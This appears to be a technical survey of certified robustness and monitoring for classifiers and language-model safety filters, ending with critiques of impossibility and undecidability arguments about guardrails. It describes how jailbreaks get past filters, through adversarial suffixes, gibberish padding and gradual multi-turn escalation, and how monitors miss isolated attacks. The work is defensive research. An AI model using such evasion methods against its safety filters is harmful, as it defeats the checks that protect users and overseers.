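The absence of an alarm proves only that no two inputs seen so far break the rule. The tests favoured the monitor because each altered image had its original in the same sequence. A real attacker can send the altered image alone, and the monitor then has nothing to compare it with unless it has already stored a similar image. The monitor is more likely to notice an attacker who searches for a successful change by submitting many slight variations of one image.

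### Detecting attacks and unfamiliar inputs

Other detectors judge each input by itself, looking for statistical signs of an attack, often in the network's internal activity, or for signs that the input is unlike the training data. Early results were poor. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties their developers had thought typical of adversarial examples were not in fact typical of them. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who didn't know which detector was in use.

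Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to expect such failures. He treated a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. Such a detector is robust at distance ε on an example x if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within ε of x. He proved that any detector robust at ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2 on the same examples.

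The classifier works as follows on an input x′ within ε/2 of x:

1. If the detector accepts x′, return the detector's answer. It is correct because x′ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search for any accepted input within ε/2 of x′ and return the detector's answer for that input.

The search always succeeds because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x′. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's answer for that input must be correct.

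The linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 illustrates the construction. Suppose the detector rejects scores between −2.5 and 2.5. At (0, 2), the score is 3. An ℓ2 change of up to 1 can lower it only to −2, which the detector rejects, so the detector is robust there at ε = 1. If an attacker moves the point by 0.5 and lowers the score to 0.5, the detector rejects the new point, but points within 0.5 of it have scores from −2 to 3. The detector accepts only positive scores in that range, so the constructed classifier gives the right answer.

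For a deep network, searching a ball for an accepted input may take far too much computation, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. Tramèr uses the theorem to test whether a detector's reported results are plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly achieved 75% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of up to 2.9. If so, the construction would give a classifier with 75% accuracy against attacks of up to 1.45, while the best known classifier had 30% accuracy against attacks of that size. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One of these 12 was designed to detect unfamiliar inputs as well as attacks.

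This doesn't prove the results were wrong, since a classifier with unlimited computation might be more robust than practical ones. Tramèr considers that unlikely because robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data, and the construction needs no extra data. The simpler explanation is that most of the developers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which give only an upper bound on robustness. The theorem also applies to detectors that read the network's internal activity, because the input determines that activity.

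Conversely, a certified classifier can be turned into a detector that rejects any input whose certified radius is below ε/2. If the clean input is classified correctly with a certified radius of at least ε/2, every accepted input within ε of it must receive the same class, because the midpoint between the two inputs lies in both certified balls. This check requires only half the radius of the certify-or-abstain rule, but its guarantee covers only examples whose clean version has a correct certificate. Published results fit this relationship. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

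### Defences that can raise a flag

Tramèr's theorem covers small changes to natural inputs. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) allows the attacker to send any inputs, but limits each side's computation. The defender publishes a model and a rule for flagging inputs, and keeps some random information private. The defence succeeds if the model answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or if the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

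For some artificial tasks, no efficient defender can succeed. Suppose each input contains a visible bit, a public encryption key and an encryption of a second bit, which is the correct label. In natural inputs the two bits are always equal, so the task is easy to learn. An attacker chooses the visible bit at random. If the encryption is secure, no efficient defender can distinguish these inputs from natural ones or label them correctly much more than half the time.

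Gluch and colleagues proved that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has either an attack of this kind or a defence. More precisely, for a given number of computing steps S, there is either an attack or a defence that uses about S steps and succeeds against every opponent using far fewer than √S steps.

The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. If the defender wins, its best strategy becomes part of the flagging rule. A private coin toss determines whether the rule flags the inputs that strategy flags or those on which the strategy and the published model disagree.

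The guarantees can be very weak. For one choice of constants, the defence either keeps the error rate at 25% or less, or changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. If about half of natural inputs were flagged, it would take roughly 100 million inputs just to reduce the standard error of the measured rate to that difference. The theorem also doesn't identify which real tasks have a defence.

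The argument needs each input to have a single correct answer, because otherwise a disagreement does not reveal an error. Gluch and colleagues constructed a task with many valid answers that has neither an attack nor a fixed defence when the gap in computation is slightly smaller. Each valid answer must advance a long calculation by some number of steps. An attacker can feed a published model its own answers until the model fails, then encrypt the question it failed on so that the question looks ordinary. A defender who computes after receiving the question can continue the calculation from that point. Under several cryptographic assumptions, this proves that computation at inference time can sometimes provide robustness that no published model of limited size can.

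### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, describe the usual procedure, which needs n labelled calibration examples that the network did not train on and a score s(x, y) that is high when class y seems a poor fit for input x. The procedure computes the score of the correct class for each calibration example and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up. The set for a new input contains every class with a score of at most q.

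With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th-lowest score. The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the score of the new input's true class is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is at most q with probability 90%. The guarantee holds for any network, but an inaccurate one produces larger sets.

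A system can use these sets as a monitor by acting when the set contains a single class and raising an alarm otherwise. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all inputs. If half the inputs get a single-class set, all the errors could fall in that half, so up to 20% of the answers the system acts on could be wrong.

An attack breaks exchangeability because the attacker alters the new input but not the calibration examples. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that imperceptible changes can greatly reduce the share of prediction sets that contain the true class. Robust versions restore the guarantee by replacing each class's score for the new input with a lower bound on that class's score over all inputs within ε. The true class then stays in the set whenever its score on the clean input was at most the threshold q.

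Massena and colleagues compute this bound from a Lipschitz constant. If the score changes by at most 2.5 per unit of distance and ε = 0.02, every score falls by 0.05. On ImageNet with the same ε and α = 0.1, their sets contained 111 of the 1,000 classes on average and included the true class 97.4% of the time. A method based on smoothing returned all 1,000 classes, which always includes the true class but gives no information, and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the Lipschitz method. Even 111 classes are too many for a system that must give one answer, and the ℓ2 limit of 0.02 is only about a seventh of the usual 36/255.

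Massena and colleagues also bound how often ordinary conformal sets, without being enlarged, would contain the true class under attack. Their bounds hold for all attack limits at once, with a chosen probability over the random draw of a separate evaluation set. They use separate data because they found an overfitting error in an earlier proof.

Other robust methods give weaker or different guarantees. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) adds noise to each input only once. Its guarantee holds on average over the noise, and an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed in advance. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) calibrates on attacked examples and can keep coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths. A better attack could still reduce coverage if the calibration attack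 misses the worst changes.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) computes scores from a representation of network traffic that the attacker's allowed changes do not alter. The attack therefore cannot change the conformal set, provided the developers have correctly identified what an attacker can change.

### Which monitors carry a proof

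Certify-or-abstain gives the strongest guarantee because the guarantee applies to each input separately. Calibrated proxies and robust conformal sets come with proofs about averages. A detector tested only against known attacks provides empirical evidence but no proof.

| Monitor | Meaning of no alarm | Meaning of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sound certificate for each input | Proof that no change within the limit altered the answer, up to any sampling error | The certificate failed, which is common on clean inputs |
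| Calibrated proxy | Proof that wrong approvals are rare on average over future inputs | The score was too low |
| Comparison with earlier inputs | Proof only about the pairs already seen | Proof that the network is not globally robust |
| Detector tested on known attacks | Evidence that the input is not one of those attacks | Evidence of an attack, often weak when attacks are rare |
| Robust conformal set with one class | Proof that the set includes the true class with a chosen probability, averaged over all inputs | No single class was selected |

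## Guarantees for text and language models

Companies that run language models often use a filter to block requests for harmful content before they reach the model. Attackers try to alter these requests so that the filter lets them through and the model answers them, which is called jailbreaking. A certificate for the filter would have to state which alterations it covers, and text has no equivalent of a change in an image's brightness that is too small to see.

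### Measuring changes to text

The smallest change to a sentence replaces, adds or removes a whole character or word, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier is certified against every one-word change to the first sentence, it must give the other two the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

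Researchers mainly use three kinds of perturbation set for text:

- **Word substitution** allows the attacker to replace up to r words or tokens without changing the length of the text. The number of changed positions is the ℓ0 or Hamming distance. Some methods allow only synonyms from a fixed list, which would exclude "hates".
- **Edit distance**, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Turning "abcdef" into "bcdefg" takes two edits, although every position changes.
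- **Added tokens** leave the original request intact. The attacker adds text at the end, in one block elsewhere, or scattered through the request.

For text, as for images, a distance limit covers some changes that alter the correct answer and misses many that do not. Attackers of language models have little reason to keep their changes small. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) points out that the added text can be obvious gibberish and longer than the request itself. An attacker can also reword a request completely while keeping its meaning. Small changes, meanwhile, can alter the correct answer. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei et al., 2025) notes that 20 added tokens can make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger.

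### Lipschitz bounds for edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) adapted the margin certificate to text in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. Their classifier, LipsLev, turns each character into a vector, slides a convolution kernel along the text, applies ReLU, sums the results over all positions and computes the class scores from the total.

Levenshtein distance compares characters, so inside the network they use a related measure for sequences of vectors, the ERP distance. Replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector costs its length. Their bound has three factors:

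1. One edit changes the sequence of character vectors by at most M(E), which is the length of the longest vector or the greatest distance between two vectors, whichever is larger.
2. The convolution multiplies that change by at most M(K), the sum of the norms of the kernel's weights at each position.
3. The last layer multiplies it by at most the norm of the difference between two classes' weights.

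The product G is meant to bound how much one edit can change one class's lead over another. The certified radius is the lead divided by G, rounded down, so a lead of 5 with G = 2 gives a radius of two edits.

However, the published theorem does not hold for every insertion. Let the letter a have the value 0 and b the value 1, and let a kernel nine characters wide subtract the value eight places ahead from the current value. Its nonzero weights are 1 and −1, so M(K) = 2. M(E) is 1, and with a difference of 1 in the last layer, G = 2. For the text "abababababababab", the first eight differences are all 0. The last eight add up to 4, because the values past the end of the text are zeros. Inserting an extra b after the eighth letter shifts the second half by one place, so four of the first eight differences become 1. The total rises to 8, so one edit changes the score by 4, twice the supposed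 maximum.

Replacements avoid this problem because they leave every other character in place. The experiments also include a check of every possible single edit, up to 85,686 for one text. LipsLev never certified a larger share of texts than this check found to be robust, so its bound may be loose enough in practice for its certificates to hold. But the theorem alone does not justify a certificate that covers insertions and deletions.

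One model correctly classified 74.8% of a set of news articles by topic. The exhaustive check found that 62.1% were both classified correctly and robust to any single edit. LipsLev certified 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. It took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check. These models had a single convolutional layer, and Brau and colleagues describe the work as a first step. Extending it to language models would require attention layers with a usable Lipschitz constant. It would also require a way to handle the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because one changed character can alter several tokens.

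### Smoothing by random deletion

RS-Del applies randomized smoothing to text and other sequences. It deletes each element of the input independently with probability p, runs the base classifier on what remains, and returns the class with the most votes over many random deletions.

To see why this gives a certificate, suppose an attacker replaces r elements, and apply the same random deletions to the original and the altered input. With probability p^r the deletions remove all r altered elements, and what remains of the two inputs is then identical. The probability μ of the winning class can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r, and with two classes the answer is safe if

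μ − 1 + p^r > 1/2.

An attacker's insertions and deletions do no more damage than the same number of replacements, so the certificate covers all three kinds of edit.

Even if every vote agrees, certifying r edits requires p^r to be at least one half, where p is the probability of deleting each element. Deleting half the elements therefore certifies at most one edit, and deleting 90% certifies at most six. Deleting 90% of a 30-token request leaves three tokens on average, which is rarely enough to tell what the request is.

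The method works better on long inputs. Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested it on a malware detector that reads the bytes of a program. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, and the maximum possible was 138. A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file, but small edits matter in malware detection. When the researchers ran a widely used set of malware-detection rules on sample files, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

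Longer texts tolerate more deletion, so Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the deletion rate depend on length. Like image noise that varies with the input, this needs a new proof, because an attacker who inserts a word also changes the rate. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that amounts to only about five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million or more.

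### Erasing added tokens

Kumar and colleagues introduced erase-and-check in 2023 as the first defence against adversarial prompts with a certificate. It protects only against attacks that make a harmful prompt look safe. It runs a safety filter on the prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the erased versions is the original request. If the filter flags the original, the procedure must block the altered prompt too. The share of harmful prompts that the filter catches without an attack is therefore also the certified share. This share was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task.

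The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt that is 30 tokens long including the added text, the counts are:

| Position of the added tokens | Most tokens added | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 411 |
| Scattered | 6 | 768,212 |
| Scattered | 20 | about 1.05 billion |

In a 30-token prompt, there are 30 ways to erase one token, 29 ways to erase a block of two neighbouring tokens, and so on down to 11 ways to erase a block of twenty. The procedure therefore checks 410 shortened prompts plus the original. If the tokens can be scattered, it must try erasing every subset of up to d tokens. With DistilBERT on an A100 graphics processor, the average time per safe prompt was 0.3 seconds for a block of up to 20 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

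More checks also mean more chances to block a safe prompt. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. But some errors are unavoidable even with a perfect filter. Erasing "bath" from "How do I make a bath bomb?" leaves a request that the filter should flag, so the procedure blocks the original, safe question. The certificate also doesn't cover attacks that replace or remove words in the original request.

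### Certificates for large models

Smoothing needs only the base model's answers, so it can also certify a filter built on a large commercial model. Chen and colleagues smoothed such filters by replacing random tokens with others from the vocabulary. They computed the certificate for the worst filter that fits the observed share of "harmful" answers, as in the Neyman-Pearson argument for Gaussian noise. Finding this filter is a knapsack problem of choosing noisy texts whose total probability matches that share under the original prompt and is as low as possible under the attacked one.

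The average certified radius on a standard set of harmful requests was 2.02 token substitutions for a filter based on GPT-4o and 6.41 for one based on Llama-3-8B. In the Llama test, however, the attacker could alter only a padded region reserved for a suffix. Published attacks often use suffixes of about 20 tokens. When Chen and colleagues attacked randomised defences with suffixes of that length, 62% to 88% of prompts were still refused. They consider these figures far too optimistic, because randomness makes a successful suffix harder to find but does not show that none exists.

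Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report a much larger average radius of 14.6 tokens for Llama-3-8B. Their method hides a random 30% of the request's tokens in each sample and takes a majority vote over the samples. They used 100,000 samples and about 450 hours of processor time on H100s.

These radii do not follow from the proof. If an attacker changes one token, 70% of the samples contain it, and the certificate must allow for all of their votes changing. The theorem requires the gap between the two classes' probabilities to exceed 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the probability that a sample hides every changed token, but the proof gives 2 − 2ρ. For one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the gap would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because it cannot be larger than 1. Even with 90% of the tokens hidden, the corrected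 formula certifies at most six changes, whereas the reported median is 28. The measured fall in one attack's success rate, from 84.2% to 1.2%, does not depend on the theorem, but it is evidence only about that attack.

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee, as stated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that the attacker's suffix stops working once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It instead assumes that the suffix has at most a small probability of still working after those changes. Both versions depend on assumptions about the attack, so neither covers an attacker who searches for a suffix that survives such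 changes.

Conversations are harder to certify than single prompts. If a model stays safe with probability at least 0.95 in every turn, the guarantee for 20 turns is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this bound for six models, including GPT-4o. They allow up to five character edits per message and use 100 samples for each cluster of similar conversations.

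One of the bounds from Liu and colleagues replaces the worst-case probability of staying safe with β, the probability that a conversation stays safe and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe states. Because β includes the requirement of staying safe, it can never exceed the exact worst-case probability of staying safe, although they present the replacement as an improvement when β is larger. They estimate β by sampling in their experiments, which does not establish that it holds for every attacker. They also state that their formal guarantee excludes attacks that work through meaning, such as gradually escalating a conversation.

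### Vassilev's theorem

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists that, for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt can defeat them. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements unprovable. It adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of the theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs.

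Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy blocks, and let C be a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument runs as follows:

1. Γ is infinite, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that the policy should also block.
2. Choose a number n, and for each prompt x in Γ consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
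3. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many x in Γ.
4. Write a program that tries every x in Γ with every possible proof, in order of length, until C accepts a proof of the statement for some x. The program then outputs that x.
5. Only the number n varies in this program, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits, far fewer than n.
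6. If the program ever stopped, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the statement about x would be false. But C accepts only true statements, so the program never stops.

For a large enough n, C cannot verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true. This conclusion about proofs of program length is sound if a program can list the prompts in Γ.

Vassilev's proof does not show that any prompt gets through. Vassilev's first example of a statement that a checker should verify is "x is an adversarial prompt that the policy deems unacceptable", but the proof uses a statement about the shortest program for x. A filter can block a prompt without determining the length of that program. Every x in the proof also comes from Γ, which Vassilev defines as the prompts that the policy blocks.

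A filter that blocks every prompt shows the gap in the argument. Γ then contains every possible prompt, and all six steps hold. There are still true statements about program length that no checker can prove, yet no prompt passes the filter. This filter is useless, but a somewhat more useful one that accepts only 100 approved questions also blocks infinitely many others, and no clever wording gets an unapproved question through.

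Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, and Vassilev offers a second theorem for them, with two cases. In one, each blocked prompt is the output of some program of at most n bits, so the statement in step 2 is false for every blocked prompt. This case does not confirm the theorem, which requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove. Vassilev counts it as confirmation because the checker cannot prove the statement, but failing to prove a false statement is not a limitation.

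In the other case, some blocked prompt needs a longer program. But n can no longer grow without limit, because a program that contains a prompt and prints it is only slightly longer than the prompt. The contradiction in step 6 therefore requires the search program, including the checker, to be shorter than such a program. A checker that stores the answers in a large table may make the search program too long. A system with only four possible prompts can store the right decision for each, so no prompt defeats it. A table for every prompt of a million tokens could never be built, but the obstacle is a lack of resources.

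### The case for monitoring and updating

NIST's practical advice has better support than the theorem. NIST recommends that teams keep trying to find new attacks before real attackers do, that developers update the guardrails as attacks emerge, and that operators limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

Liu and colleagues cite a gradual-escalation attack that succeeded almost every time within ten turns, and human testers who broke deployed defences in more than 70% of attempts. Certificates for large models cover at most a few token changes, so developers can rely only on tests for anything beyond that.

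Vassilev's discussion of ambiguity also points to a limit. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be asking for history, academic cryptography or instructions for a crime. Two people can send the same words with different intentions, and a filter that receives only the words must treat both requests alike. The encrypted inputs that Gluch and colleagues constructed are another reason to doubt that a fixed filter can always succeed, although they involve artificial tasks.

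None of this rules out proofs about narrower properties, such as a limit on which files a model can open. Each certificate covers a particular version of a filter, so it has to be computed again when the filter changes.

### Undecidability and fixed networks

A different argument that verification is impossible starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a program runs another program, M, and produces a harmful output if M ever stops. The first program is safe if and only if M runs forever. An algorithm that could judge the safety of every program could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

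The theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory and running time, whereas a classifier with fixed weights performs a limited number of operations on each input and then stops. Text of bounded length has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in principle check them all. For images treated as real numbers, the exact verifiers described earlier can determine whether a ReLU network is robust. Robustness is therefore decidable in both cases, and the difficulty is the amount of computation required.

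If a request has 30 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, about 3 million texts differ from the request in one token. A filter that reads 1,000 texts per second could check them in 50 minutes. About 4.4 trillion texts differ in two tokens, and checking them would take nearly 140 years. Checking those that differ in three would take more than 100 million years.

Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to avoid undecidability by building only systems that are guaranteed to stop. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that checking a property across all possible finite systems is still undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle a safety property for any one fixed, finite system, but argues that this can take an impractical amount of computation for the most complex properties.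 Certifying one network requires checking only that network, usually for a much simpler property.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always predict whether a safety property will survive the next change. This is a stronger obstacle for a system that rewrites itself without limit than for a filter updated by developers, who can test or verify each new version before releasing it. A language model that can run programs and store unlimited notes between steps is closer to the systems that Rice's theorem covers. Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every program. Developers can still prove a particular program safe, or restrict its memory, running time and permissions until a proof becomes possible.
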